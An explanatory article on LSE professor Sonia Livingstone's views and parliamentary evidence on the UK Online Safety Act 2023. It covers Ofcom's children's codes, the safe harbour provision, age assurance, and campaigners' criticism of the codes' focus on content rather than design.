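# Sonia Livingstone on the UK Online Safety Act and Ofcom's children's codes

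## Sonia Livingstone and the law on children's online safety

Sonia Livingstone is a professor of media and communications at the London School of Economics (LSE) who studies children's lives online. She supports legal regulation of online services, above all of how companies design and run them, but has been dissatisfied with the UK's approach under the *Online Safety Act 2023*. After Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, published its guide to tackling online harms, Livingstone (2025) called for more and smarter regulation in *Child online safety* and urged the government to push back against Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others in the industry who want less.

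### Career and affiliations

Livingstone trained as a psychologist and has published 23 books on media audiences, many of them about children. LSE's staff profile, *Sonia Livingstone*, lists advisory work for Ofcom, the UK government, the European Commission and UNICEF, among others. Some of this work long predates the Act. In 2008 Livingstone contributed to a Home Office task force's good practice guidance for social networking services, and in 2017 served as special adviser to a House of Lords committee examining children's use of the internet.

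Much of the research behind this advice comes from EU Kids Online, a network that Livingstone founded with European Commission funding. It covers 33 countries, according to *Sonia Livingstone*, a profile from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE). Its researchers study both the benefits and the risks of the internet for children. Global Kids Online, which Livingstone founded with UNICEF's research office, does similar work worldwide.

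The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child dates from 1989 and was not written with the internet in mind. In a 2017 report for the Children's Commissioner for England, Livingstone and two co-authors argued for an official statement on how the Convention applies online, and Livingstone later helped to draft one. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child published it in March 2021 as *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights*, which explains how governments should carry out the Convention in the digital environment.

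General comment No. 25 interprets every other right using four principles: non-discrimination, the best interests of the child, survival and development, and respect for children's views. Webwise's *In our own words*, a version for young people, explains that the best-interests principle requires adults, including those in government and business, to do what is best for children rather than for themselves.

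A child-rights approach to policy weighs children's rights to protection, privacy, expression, information and participation together. On this view, keeping children safe by shutting them out of a service has a drawback, because they lose whatever the service gave them. Age assurance, which means estimating or verifying a user's age, raises a related difficulty, since a service may have to check everybody to find the children. In *How can we make the internet safe for children in practice?*, Livingstone (2023) treated the question of who is a child online as a political and policy challenge in its own right.

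The Act partly matches the child-rights approach. Under section 1, the duties on companies are meant to secure, among other things, a higher standard of protection for children than for adults and respect for users' freedom of expression and privacy. The section does not mention children's participation.

Livingstone also has close ties to the 5Rights Foundation, a campaign group founded by Baroness Beeban Kidron, a filmmaker and crossbench member of the House of Lords. 5Rights funded the Digital Futures Commission, where Livingstone led research on children's play, the use of education data and guidance for designers of digital products. LSE contributed in kind, and LEGO gave some support in 2020/21. A permanent successor, the Digital Futures for Children centre, opened at LSE on 21 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Act became law. LSE's *Launching Digital Futures for Children*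 (2023) names Livingstone as the centre's director and Kidron as its chair. 5Rights helps fund the centre, and 5Rights Foundation's *Digital Futures for Children centre* lists supporting "an evidence base for advocacy" among the centre's purposes. According to 5Rights Foundation's *New 5Rights-LSE Research Centre to Shape Digital Futures for Children*, Livingstone said at the launch that the centre's first large project was to map the changes companies had made for children in response to regulation.

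Kidron also sat on the parliamentary committee that examined the draft Bill in 2021, and questioned Livingstone as a witness. The Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) records that Kidron first declared an interest: Livingstone was "a close colleague", Kidron had worked closely on the general comment, and Livingstone was in charge of a commission that 5Rights had set up. 5Rights had its own stake in the Bill, and earlier in the session another witness, William Perrin of the Carnegie UK Trust, had called a 5Rights amendment very promising.

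5Rights campaigns for stronger rules and helps to pay for a centre that studies what such rules achieve. Agreement among Livingstone, the centre and 5Rights is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected parties would be. These ties are on the public record and are no reason to dismiss the research. A finding in a centre report is not necessarily Livingstone's own opinion, and a 5Rights demand may go further than either.

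### What the Act requires

The government published the *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) in May 2021 and introduced the Bill in March 2022. The Bill received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023. Ofcom released its draft children's codes on 8 May 2024, in a set of documents totalling 1,378 pages, according to *Ofcom's New Consultation Documents Demonstrate the Limits of Social Media Regulation* (Bernard, 2024). It published the final codes on 24 April 2025, and they came into force on 25 July 2025.

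As passed, the Act covers search services and "user-to-user" services, where users can come across what others have posted. These include social media platforms and many online games. A company based abroad is covered if its service has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK market. It is also covered if people in the UK can use the service and there are reasonable grounds to think its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. These rules do not apply to email, text messages or live one-to-one voice calls, and sites that publish their own pornography have separate duties.

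Each provider must carry out a children's access assessment to determine whether people under 18 are likely to use its service. A provider can conclude that children have no access only if it uses age verification or age estimation that normally keeps them out. Barring children in the terms of service is not enough. If children can get in, the provider must assess whether a significant number of them use the service, or whether it is of a kind likely to attract a significant number. The count of existing users must be based on evidence of who actually uses the service, rather than the audience the company intended. If a provider does not carry out the assessment, the Act treats the service as likely to be accessed by children until the provider completes it.

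Services that children are likely to use must meet the children's safety duties, which begin with the children's risk assessment in section 11 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. The provider must assess how likely children in different age groups are to meet each kind of harmful content and how severe the harm could be, taking account of the service's algorithms and how easily, quickly and widely content spreads. The assessment must also cover functions that let adults search for or contact children, features that affect how much children use the service (autoplay is the Act's example), and the business model. Before making any significant change to the service's design or operation, the provider must assess the risks of that change.

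Under section 12, a provider must take proportionate measures in the design or operation of its service to manage the risks it identified in its risk assessment, and must run systems that keep harmful content away from children. Whether a measure is proportionate depends in particular on the assessment's findings and on the provider's size and capacity. The duty to keep content away from children is stricter for some classes of content than for others.

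| Class of content | What it includes | What a user-to-user service must aim to do |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority | Pornography, other than text; content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders | Prevent children of any age from encountering it |
| Priority | Abuse or incitement to hatred based on characteristics such as race, religion or sex; bullying; encouragement or depiction of serious violence; dangerous stunts; encouragement to take harmful substances | Protect children in the age groups judged to be at risk |
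| Non-designated | Other kinds of content that present a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of UK children | Protect children in the age groups judged to be at risk, for the kinds of content that the provider's risk assessment has identified |

For primary priority content, the provider must use age verification or age estimation that is "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child, unless the service's terms ban that kind of content for all users. Search services have a somewhat lighter duty, which is to minimise the risk that children encounter harmful content in search results.

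Much therefore depends on the provider's own assessment. The provider decides which age groups are "judged to be at risk", and if its assessment identifies some kinds of non-designated content but misses another, the section 12 duties do not cover the kind it missed. Section 13 also limits the duty to keep harmful content away from children to cases where the risk comes from the nature of the content "rather than the fact of its dissemination". That duty probably does not cover dieting videos that are each harmless alone but that an algorithm serves by the hundred to a child with an eating disorder. The broader duty to manage risks through design and operation has no such restriction, so section 12 may still cover this example.

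The dieting videos also show the difference between a systemic duty and takedown. A systemic duty is a legal duty covering how a service is designed and run, including its recommendation algorithms and default settings. Takedown is the removal of individual items after they are posted. Takedown does little for the child in the example, since no single video is objectionable, whereas a systemic duty can oblige the company to change what its algorithm recommends. The Act uses both. Section 10 requires services to "swiftly take down" illegal content once they become aware of it. Section 12 has no equivalent requirement for content that is legal but harmful to children. It lists content moderation, including taking content down, as one of eight areas where a provider may have to act, alongside the design of algorithms, user support and staff policies. In her evidence to the Joint Committee on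 the Draft Online Safety Bill, Livingstone prioritised algorithms over individual items of content.

### The codes and the safe harbour

A company cannot tell from such general duties how much it must do, so the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom to write codes of practice that recommend particular measures. Ofcom must consult industry, the Children's Commissioner and people who represent children's interests, among others, before it sends a draft to the Secretary of State. The Secretary of State can direct changes on limited grounds such as national security or public health, and otherwise lays the draft before Parliament, where either House has 40 days to reject it.

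For children's safety, Ofcom produced the Protection of Children Codes of Practice, or children's codes. The Society for Computers and Law (SCL) reported in *Ofcom publishes final guidance on protecting children under Online Safety Act 2023* (2025) that the final package contained more than 40 measures for social media, search and gaming services. Under section 51 of the Act, the section 12 duties did not take effect until the first code covering them did, which is why companies did not have to comply until 21 months after Royal Assent.

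The codes are optional, and a provider may meet its duties in another way as long as it has particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy. Departing from a code does not by itself expose the provider to legal proceedings. When a provider uses alternative measures, Ofcom must consider how far they extend across the eight areas in section 12. Ofcom and the courts must also take relevant parts of the code into account.

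Following the code is the safer course because section 49 provides a safe harbour. The law treats a provider as complying with a duty if it takes the measures that a code recommends for that duty and that are relevant to its service. Suppose a video app's risk assessment identifies a danger that no measure in the codes addresses. If the app has adopted every relevant measure, it counts as having met its section 12 duties, even if it does nothing about that danger. Critics of the codes have emphasised this gap. The safe harbour covers only the duties listed in section 49, which do not include the risk assessment duty in section 11, so a company cannot use the codes to excuse a careless assessment.

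Schedule 13 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom to fine a provider for breaches up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The 10% figure is greater once that revenue passes £180 million. According to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025), Ofcom has decided to count only global revenue from the relevant parts of regulated services, so for a company with large businesses elsewhere the maximum is well below 10% of its total revenue. Any fine must be proportionate to the failure, and Ofcom must consider what the company has done to remedy it. Ofcom cannot impose more than the amount it proposed in its provisional notice.

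## Evidence and argument while the Bill was before Parliament, 2021 to 2023

On 23 September 2021, four months after the government published the draft Bill, Livingstone answered questions from the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill. The other three witnesses on the panel were William Perrin of the Carnegie UK Trust, Durham University law professor Clare McGlynn, and Edina Harbinja, a senior lecturer in media and privacy law at Aston University. All four wanted new legal duties for companies but disagreed about what those duties should cover.

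Livingstone first pointed out that the draft applied only to search engines and user-to-user services, so it did not cover a pornography site that published its own films and let nobody else post. She said research had found that pornography on such sites was children's number one concern. McGlynn wanted the law to cover pornography companies even if they removed their user-generated functions, so that they could not easily escape it that way.

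### Algorithms and takedown

Livingstone's larger argument concerned legal content that can still do harm, such as posts about suicide, self-harm and anorexia. Livingstone told the committee that individual items are often harmless but do damage when algorithms collect them and direct them at people who are already vulnerable. Livingstone therefore argued that regulation should concentrate on the mechanisms that rank and recommend content, and "focus a bit less on individual pieces".

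Suppose a 14-year-old recovering from an eating disorder watches a few videos about low-calorie lunches all the way through. The app's algorithm treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more of the same, then gym routines, then before-and-after photographs. After two weeks, 60% of the posts in the feed are about losing weight. None of these posts encourages an eating disorder or breaks the app's rules.

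Under takedown, a moderator judges one post at a time. If the child's mother reports all 60, the moderator compares each with the rules and leaves it up, and the next day's feed looks the same. The company could ban all posts about dieting, but then everyone else who writes or reads about food and exercise would lose them too.

Under a systemic duty, the company has to examine its feed and should find out, ideally before anyone complains, how its algorithm affects a child who lingers on weight-loss posts. It could then cap these posts at, say, 5 in every 100 for all under-18s, or stop treating viewing time as a request for more. The posts stay up for people who look for them, and Ofcom can use the company's data to check whether the cap works, without ruling on individual posts. Because the cap applies to every child, the company needs to know which users are children, but not which of them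 have an eating disorder.

A systemic duty does much less about harm from a single item. A woman whose former partner has posted an intimate picture of her wants it gone, and a better recommendation algorithm will not remove it. McGlynn wanted a regulator that could order takedowns directly, to help victims like her. McGlynn complained that the draft Bill left them to "sit back, watch and wait" for codes of practice, whereas Australia had just changed its law so that its regulator could order removal within 24 hours. McGlynn also called systems and processes "absolutely essential" and wanted both approaches. Livingstone had asked for less attention to individual items, not for none, so they disagreed mainly about priorities.

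Harbinja worried that platforms would remove too much, because a company that is unsure whether a post counts as harmful will delete it to be safe. Harbinja noted that Google had admitted as much to a House of Lords inquiry, and proposed that Parliament make seriously harmful content illegal and drop the vague category of content that is "legal but harmful".

Livingstone's approach avoids part of this problem, since a company can change a feed without deleting anything. But ranking also affects who gets heard, and people whose posts are moved down the feed may never find out. Perrin sympathised with the owner of the *Daily Mail*, which had complained that Google abruptly pushed its pages down the search results without explanation. Perrin thought the draft gave Ofcom enough power to demand explanations from companies but didn't make clear what Ofcom could then share with others.

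The focus on algorithms also led Livingstone to defend anonymity. If amplification causes most of the harm, the regulator does not have to trace everyone who posts something hostile. Harbinja agreed that anonymity was vital, especially for people from minorities and those who have not come out. Perrin wanted more research and suggested tools that would let users see only posts from people with verified identities. Livingstone still wanted platforms to identify the "bad actors" behind bots and disinformation, which presumably means lifting anonymity for some of them.

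### A single duty of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The draft Bill contained separate duties covering illegal content, harm to children and, more weakly, harm to adults. Perrin and colleagues wanted to add one overarching duty. Perrin's model was the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, whose general duty has lasted through decades of change in the workplace. In written evidence, Carnegie UK argued that targeting categories of content instead of systems made the draft complex and risked failing to address the root causes of harm.

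Livingstone supported the single duty because risks to victims "interlink and cross platforms". A stranger might meet a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and then use a photograph for blackmail. A law that lists harms separately would treat this as several problems, and each company might see only one of them. A single duty would make each company consider everything that happens on its own service. It would not by itself make the game and messaging companies work together, so it addresses risks that interlink better than risks that cross platforms.

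Harbinja rejected the comparison with health and safety law, calling the analogy between tripping on a floor and speech on the internet "completely inadequate". Courts and statutes have given "duty of care" a settled meaning over many years, and Harbinja wanted the Bill to use "duty to take steps" instead. Livingstone had deferred to others on the legal phrasing and could have accepted this. But even with new wording, restricting speech may limit people's freedom of expression in a way that repairing a floor does not. Any broad duty therefore needs some protection for other rights.

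The witnesses also differed over collective harm. Livingstone wanted the Bill to cover disinformation, because false claims about vaccines or elections damage public health and democracy even where nobody can point to an individual victim. Harbinja replied, after Livingstone had left, that human rights law starts from the individual and that a diverse society will struggle to agree on what harms a group, giving blasphemy as an example. The objection is good where the alleged harm is offence, but weaker for false claims about vaccines, since officials can count infections and deaths.

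Before Livingstone left, Baroness Kidron asked whether the government had lost sight of activity by making the Bill about content. Livingstone answered that people were using "content" in two senses. It can mean a type of material, such as pornography, and Parliament should decide which types to regulate. It can also mean anything that a digital service records, including a message from a stranger to a child. Such a message may look entirely innocent ("how was school?"), and the danger lies in the contact. Livingstone wanted the law to treat the two separately and to address contact mainly through systems and risk assessments.

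### Risk assessments and vulnerable children

The draft Bill left companies to assess their own risks. Livingstone wanted the regulator to set minimum standards for these assessments and companies to publish them. She also wanted the evidence to come from victims' experience rather than from whatever a provider chose to include. She considered a fixed checklist inadequate because risks change with technology and social habits.

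Darren Jones MP was sceptical because companies already have to publish statements on modern slavery in their supply chains, and these were widely recognised as "hopeless", though Jones granted that the enforcement context was very different. Livingstone found this depressing and replied that Parliament should write the requirement into the Bill and link it to enforcement powers. Livingstone added that the government could surely find examples of risk assessments that work, but did not name one, so Jones's doubt remained largely unanswered.

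Enforcement alone also cannot reveal risks that a company keeps to itself, so the regulator would need some other way to identify them. Livingstone's test case was Instagram, which, according to recent reports in the *Wall Street Journal*, had known it was harming vulnerable girls.

Livingstone wanted the assessments to cover both safety and the effects of safety measures on privacy, civil liberties and equality, so that the law would not require action that "tramples on other rights". This provides some of the protection that a broad duty of care needs. It also makes the assessments longer and harder to judge, because there is no common scale for weighing a child's safety against the same child's privacy.

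Livingstone also objected to the draft's test of harm, which referred to a "child of ordinary sensibilities". Most of the research finds that the risk falls on children who are already vulnerable, and Livingstone compared these children to people with underlying conditions during the Covid pandemic. Most people could withstand the virus, but society still had to deal with both the virus and the conditions that made it dangerous. If a service has a million child users and a feature seriously harms 2% of them, it harms 20,000 children, even if the ordinary child is unharmed.

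Livingstone told the committee that researchers disagreed about the strength of the evidence on mental harm, that the UK had too little research, and that Ofcom relied largely on self-reported data. If online harm usually combines with other problems in a child's life, it is also difficult to show how much of the damage a particular app caused.

### Media literacy

The draft Online Safety Bill had a chapter that would have rewritten Ofcom's duty to promote media literacy, which dates from the *Communications Act 2003*. Academics usually define media literacy as the ability to access, analyse, evaluate and create communications. Livingstone (2021) compared the old wording with the new in *Why is media literacy prominent in the UK’s draft Online Safety Bill*. She welcomed the attention to media literacy and the return of critical evaluation, which Ofcom had left out of its definition in 2003.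 But she thought the draft treated the public more as consumers than as citizens. The draft also did not mention creating content.

Some of the criticisms were practical. Livingstone said education takes "years, not hours", and the draft gave the job to Ofcom, a market regulator, without explaining how it would work with the Department for Education. Programmes aimed at everybody tend to help people who are already well off, so the draft should have singled out those at higher risk. Livingstone also wanted evaluations to measure whether harm had fallen rather than whether people had enjoyed a campaign.

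Livingstone did not accept media literacy education as a substitute for regulating companies. Her underlying concern was that when regulation gets difficult, politicians can call for media literacy instead, which shifts the blame and the burden onto the people who suffer the harm. Education also depends partly on the companies, because people cannot learn to "read" a service whose design is opaque.

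At the September hearing, Livingstone asked for clear recognition that citizens in a democracy, including children, need media literacy, and for the Department for Education to take responsibility for it. Lord Knight invited further written ideas on how Ofcom and the department could work together. According to Lee Edwards, another LSE professor, Livingstone had also argued at an LSE roundtable that summer that the Bill should state digital rights explicitly. When the government published a separate media literacy strategy, *A missed opportunity* (Livingstone, 2021) criticised its preoccupation with online safety.

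The government then dropped the chapter. In June 2022 Baroness Merron asked in the Lords about the decision to leave media literacy out of the Bill. The minister replied that Ofcom already had a duty under the 2003 Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 20th June 2022* (2022), a copy of the official record. Another minister, Viscount Camrose, gave much the same answer the following March, as Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2023) records. Parliament added new media literacy duties to the Bill before it became law.

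### Age assurance

In July 2023, near the end of the Bill's passage, Livingstone wrote a post asking how a company can protect children if it does not know which users are children. The post, which the media law blog Inforrm republished in full, developed from a speech to European policymakers and drew on a pan-European survey by EU Kids Online. Only a quarter of 9- to 16-year-olds in the survey always felt safe online, and 10% never did. In some countries as many as half said something online had upset them in the past year, double the figure in the previous survey. Hate was the most common risk, and exposure to self-harm content had grown the most.

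Only 14% of the children changed their privacy settings after a bad experience, and 12% reported the problem online. Fewer than a third of parents used parental controls, partly because they did not know how the controls worked or whether they were effective. These figures make a good case for protection by default, since a safeguard that somebody has to switch on will not reach most children. They are weaker evidence of harm, because a child can be upset without being harmed and the answers are self-reports, a kind of evidence that Livingstone had told the committee Ofcom relied on too much.

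Livingstone set out two ways to design services for children:

- **A child-friendly public space.** The service is suitable for children by default, like a public park, and people prove that they are adults only for particular exceptions, as they do when buying alcohol in a shop.
- **Age-checking everyone.** The company finds out every user's age and gives each person a version to match.

Livingstone saw difficulties with both and did not choose between them. The park needs fewer checks, but somebody has to decide what is civil enough for a space that adults also use. Checking everyone leaves adults freer once they have passed, but it reduces everybody's privacy. It also relies on age being a good guide to what a child can cope with, and Livingstone pointed out that children of the same age vary hugely.

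Livingstone did not oppose age assurance in principle. The post noted that Google said it had already estimated the age of all its signed-in users, though not very transparently. Livingstone and colleagues had argued in euCONSENT, a project funded by the European Commission, that age assurance must respect children's privacy and their freedom to explore their identity or seek confidential help without a parent's consent. They had also argued that it must work for children who have no government ID, live in care or have a disability, and "whatever the colour of their face". Livingstone judged that many existing systems failed to respect all of these rights, and warned that badly designed rules could lead businesses to shut children out of services that benefit them.

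### The demands and the final Act

The Joint Committee published its report on 14 December 2021, according to Parliament's record. The government replied in March 2022 with DCMS's *Government response to the Joint Committee report*. The recommendations it lists overlap heavily with Livingstone's evidence. They include recommendations on the definition of content harmful to children, pornography, minimum standards for age assurance, and safety by design as a response to societal harm. The committee also questioned the "ordinary sensibilities" test and wanted the Bill to name known harms, according to *Joint Committee Report on Draft Online Safety Bill*, a summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

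It is hard to say how much of this was Livingstone's doing, because the final Act shows only which demands succeeded. According to 5Rights, which welcomed the committee's report, the committee heard at least 50 witnesses and received over 200 written submissions. Several witnesses made the same points as Livingstone, and Kidron, a close colleague of hers, sat on the committee.

| Livingstone's demand | What the 2023 Act does | Result |
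|---|---|---|
| Cover pornography sites without user content | Places separate duties on sites that publish their own pornography | Met |
| Drop the "child of ordinary sensibilities" test | Asks instead about significant harm to "an appreciable number" of children | Met |
| Preserve anonymity | Allows anonymous accounts; the largest services must offer adults the option of verifying their identity | Met |
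| Set minimum standards for risk assessments and enforce them | Requires "suitable and sufficient" assessments of listed matters, and lets Ofcom fine companies | Met |
| Make risk assessments public | Requires only the largest user-to-user and search services to publish a summary | Partly met |
| Weigh other rights | Protects freedom of expression and privacy, with less on equality and nothing on children's participation | Partly met |
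| Regulate algorithms that aggregate and target | Makes companies assess and manage the risks, but limits the duty to keep harmful content away from children | Partly met |
| Treat contact separately from content | Makes companies assess functions that let adults contact children, but still defines harm mainly through content | Partly met |
| Cover disinformation and collective harm | Creates a false communications offence and an advisory committee, but no general duty on companies to tackle legal disinformation | Partly met |
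| Promote media literacy for citizens, through schools | Extends Ofcom's duty to cover disinformation, but gives the Department for Education no role | Partly met |
| Make age assurance respect all of children's rights | Tells Ofcom to consider expression, privacy, ease of use and whether checks work for all kinds of user | Partly met |
| Create a single duty of care | Keeps separate duties | Not met |
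| Include a statement of digital rights | Contains none | Not met |

Livingstone had the most success on points that Parliament could settle by changing a definition or adding a category of service. Parliament did not adopt the single duty of care, which would have meant rebuilding the Bill, and its absence affects some of the other results. It matters a good deal under the Act whether the harm to the 14-year-old came from the dieting posts themselves or from the number of them, which would matter less under one broad duty. The child probably has to rely on the Act's more general duty to manage risks through design, and how much protection that gives depends largely on the measures Ofcom chose for its codes.

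## Criticism of Ofcom's codes after the Act

In May 2024, the month Ofcom released its draft children's codes, the Digital Futures for Children centre published the first results of the mapping project that Livingstone had announced at its launch. In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Steve Wood (2024), a former regulator turned academic and consultant, asked whether new laws had led companies to change their services for children. The findings are Wood's, though Livingstone and Kidron signed the foreword.

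### What regulation had changed by 2024

In late 2023 Wood wrote to 50 companies in social media, messaging, streaming, gaming and generative AI to ask what they had changed since 2017, and why. Eight replied, none fully. Wood therefore examined the public announcements of four companies whose services children use heavily: Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat. Wood counted 128 changes between 2017 and early 2024: 61 announced by Meta, 31 by TikTok, 25 by Google and 11 by Snap.

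| Kind of change | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| By-default protection | Accounts that start as private | 63 |
| Tools that a user or parent must switch on | Parental controls | 37 |
| Information | Screen-time reminders | 21 |
| Support | Ways to report a problem | 7 |

The companies announced 42 of these changes in 2021, more than in any other year, and 25 of the 42 were by-default protections. The Age Appropriate Design Code, a UK data protection code separate from the Online Safety Act, came into full effect that September. It covers default privacy settings for children, among other things. Wood concluded that regulation was driving a significant number of the changes.

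The evidence for this is circumstantial. Only five announcements mentioned any law, and all five named European ones. Bad publicity may also explain part of the peak, since the *Wall Street Journal* published its reports on Instagram that September. It can't easily explain the changes companies made earlier, over the summer. Wood warned that the number of announcements a company makes does not show how safe its services are.

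The smaller case of Poki, a free games site with more than 60 million users, is more persuasive. Poki was tracking children by default and sharing their data with other companies. 5Rights confronted Poki, and after eight months the site had raised its default privacy settings, ended precise location tracking and stopped using profiles to target advertising. It made these changes only in the UK, where the design code applies. If Poki had changed its mind about children's privacy, it would presumably have made them everywhere. However, the account comes from 5Rights and concerns privacy rather than harmful content.

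None of this is much evidence about the Online Safety Act, whose children's safety duties were not yet in force. Most of Wood's 11 recommendations were about getting better evidence. Wood wanted the government to amend the Act so that researchers could obtain company data on child safety, and wanted regulators to consult on how to measure results, including the effects on children's wider rights. Wood also found that companies had responded most clearly to explicit rules, such as the EU's ban on targeting advertising at children, and risked delaying changes where guidance was vague. Wood wanted regulators' codes to be as ambitious as the legislation behind them, and not to "muddy or water it down".

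Livingstone and Kidron were blunter about the companies in the foreword, where they wrote that researchers without company data are "blindfolded" and called the eight replies one of the starkest numbers in the report. They left open whether Ofcom's new powers to demand information would help, and did not criticise its draft codes. They also wrote that changes made by design and default had the most impact. This is plausible, but Wood counted announcements and did not measure the effects on children. A follow-up study, described in LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), found that the companies did not keep up the emphasis on defaults.

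### Livingstone's comments in early 2025

Ofcom published its first codes under the Act, the illegal harms codes, on 16 December 2024. They deal with crimes such as child sexual abuse and terrorism. The final children's codes followed four months later. In BBC News' *Social media given 'last chance' to tackle illegal posts*, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, warned that calls to ban children from social media would grow if companies did not change.

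Livingstone's post *Child online safety – next steps for regulation, policy and practice*, published on an LSE blog on 15 January 2025, responded to Ofcom's guide to tackling online harms, which at that date almost certainly means the illegal harms codes. She was listed on the draft agenda to speak the day before at Westminster eForum's conference *Child online safety in the UK*, which assessed those codes.

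The post says critics complain that Ofcom's guidelines do not go far enough. Livingstone analysed their concerns and concluded that the UK needed "more and smarter regulation". "Smarter" meant, at the least, regulation that keeps up with how children use the internet. She therefore broadly agreed with the critics, though not necessarily with each of their objections. The call to resist Musk and Zuckerberg was directed at the government rather than Ofcom, which makes sense because Ofcom can rewrite a code but cannot stop ministers from asking Parliament to weaken the Act.

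In February 2025 Livingstone was the guest on an episode of Parent Zone's *The Tech Shock podcast* (2025) about children's rights and regulation. In its introduction to the episode, Parent Zone warned that algorithms promote harmful content, and that parental controls and age verification can infringe children's rights. The second warning resembles what Livingstone wrote about age assurance in 2023.

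### Content and design

Campaigners made the more detailed case against the codes. 5Rights and ten other organisations, including the NSPCC and the Molly Rose Foundation, sent MPs a joint briefing for a debate in Parliament on 26 February 2025, 5Rights Foundation's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025). Neither Livingstone nor the Digital Futures for Children centre signed it.

The groups argued that the codes were "almost exclusively concerned with content". Most of the measures, such as moderation, reporting and complaints, take effect only after harmful content is already on the service. Yet Ofcom's own register of risks, which sets out the evidence on how children come to harm, described dangers in the design of services, such as livestreaming, disappearing posts, and algorithms that lead children down "rabbit holes" of harmful content. The groups complained that the codes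 did not address these features.

The groups pointed out that section 1 of the Act makes safety by design one of the law's purposes. For example, a service could switch off gifts and comments on children's livestreams. A stranger watching a 12-year-old livestream from her bedroom could then not send her virtual gifts or use the comments to ask which school she goes to. If the service leaves those features on, a moderator who receives a report the next morning can ban the stranger, but by then the stranger knows the answer.

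In 2021 Livingstone asked Parliament to concentrate on algorithms rather than individual posts, and in the 2024 foreword she favoured changes to design. Neither statement was about Ofcom's codes.

Ofcom replied to part of this when it published the illegal harms codes, saying that the largest and riskiest platforms were not yet using many of the measures. The groups had complained that Ofcom would recommend only what somebody in the industry had already tried. Both can be true, since a measure may be familiar on one platform and new to another. But if Ofcom waits for companies to test a safeguard, they can delay the rule by not testing it. Wood had similarly complained about companies and governments that cite missing evidence as a reason to do nothing, when the companies themselves have failed to record it.

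The groups also objected that the codes would treat a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old alike. Ofcom had answered that there was too little "independent evidence" on using age assurance to sort children into age groups. In response, the groups cited Wood's report, among other research. Wood describes services that vary with age, such as Pinterest, which limits who can message users under 16, and Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, which filters strong language from their text chat by default. Wood did not test whether these services get children's ages right, so the report does not settle Ofcom's doubt. Livingstone also remarked in 2023 that children of the same age vary hugely, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on age bands.

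### Risks that a service has identified

The safe harbour makes any gap in the codes more serious. Ofcom's *Volume 1 overview scope and regulatory approach*, part of the April 2025 package, confirmed that services must assess risks from kinds of harmful content that the Act does not list. Services must therefore assess some risks that the codes' measures do not address, and a company that follows the codes can lawfully take no action on those risks.

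5Rights Foundation's *5Rights Consultation Response to Ofcom's Children's Safety Code* had raised this in July 2024. The Online Safety Act Network warned that the draft children's codes had inherited the weaknesses of the illegal harms codes. In the February debate, Jeremy Wright MP said Ofcom's narrow view of harm mattered so much because of the safe harbour, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025). 5Rights also feared that companies would drop existing protections, though it did not say any had done so. Some companies search for harmful material before anyone reports it, but the codes did not include this, so a company could stop doing it and keep its safe harbour. These arguments come from 5Rights, its allies and some MPs, and should not be credited to Livingstone.

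In its defence, Ofcom said it could recommend only measures it had assessed and found proportionate, so it could not simply tell companies to deal with every risk they identified. The groups replied that Ofcom was counting the costs to companies without weighing them against the costs to victims and public services.

The difference can decide whether a measure gets into the codes. Suppose a safeguard would cost companies £2 million a year and prevent 100 serious cases of harm. If each case costs the victim, the police and the health service a total of £30,000, the safeguard saves £3 million and is worth having. If Ofcom leaves out the costs of harm, it counts only the £2 million cost to companies. In practice, nobody knows in advance how many cases a safeguard will prevent, and companies own much of the data that would help to estimate the number.

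The groups wanted measures that set a result instead of prescribing steps. Ofcom has a fair objection to relying on these alone. The Act says that companies must be able to tell from a code what its measures involve, and Wood had found that explicit rules worked best. A general duty to fix whatever the risk assessment finds also gives a company a reason to find fewer risks, so it would need the minimum standards for risk assessments that Livingstone asked for in 2021. But the codes could include a general measure as well as specific ones, and the groups noted that some measures in the draft children's codes were not precise anyway.

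Ofcom kept its approach in the final codes of April 2025. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, Dawes (2025) promised that the codes would make life online safer for children. Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, was unpersuaded, and recalled in Family Law's *Statement from the Children's Commissioner on Ofcom's new Children's Safety Codes* (2025) that she had criticised the proposals the year before. The Guardian reported that the Molly Rose Foundation found the codes "overly cautious" and wanted annual targets for reducing harm. Ofcom rejected de Souza's criticism and said children would see less harmful content.

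### Contact between children and strangers

Grooming is a crime, so Ofcom put its main protections against it in the illegal harms codes instead of the children's codes. These include default settings that make it harder for strangers to find or message a child. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed*, these defaults apply only to services with a high risk of grooming, whereas the Age Appropriate Design Code expects them on every service that children are likely to use. The provider of a small drawing app with a chat function might wrongly judge its risk to be low, leave children's profiles open to search, and learn of the mistake only after a child has been harmed.

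5Rights had also complained that the draft children's codes did too little about direct messaging, and asked Ofcom to consider the two sets of codes together. Livingstone had argued in 2021 that the law should treat contact separately from content. Wood's figures suggest that companies had given contact less attention than content, with 16 of the 128 changes dealing mainly with contact risks and 56 with content. Some of the 41 changes that Wood classed as cross-cutting, a group that includes privacy, may also have kept strangers away.

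In March 2026 Ofcom went beyond the codes and demanded that large platforms do more against grooming. SCL's *Tech firms commit to stronger anti-grooming measures in response to Ofcom demands* (2026) reported commitments from Snap, Meta and Roblox, and CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026) detailed them. Snapchat would by default stop strangers from contacting children, and Meta would hide teenagers' lists of connections by default. Roblox offered parents a way to switch off chat for under-16s, which protects only the children whose parents use it.

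### The Additional Safety Measures

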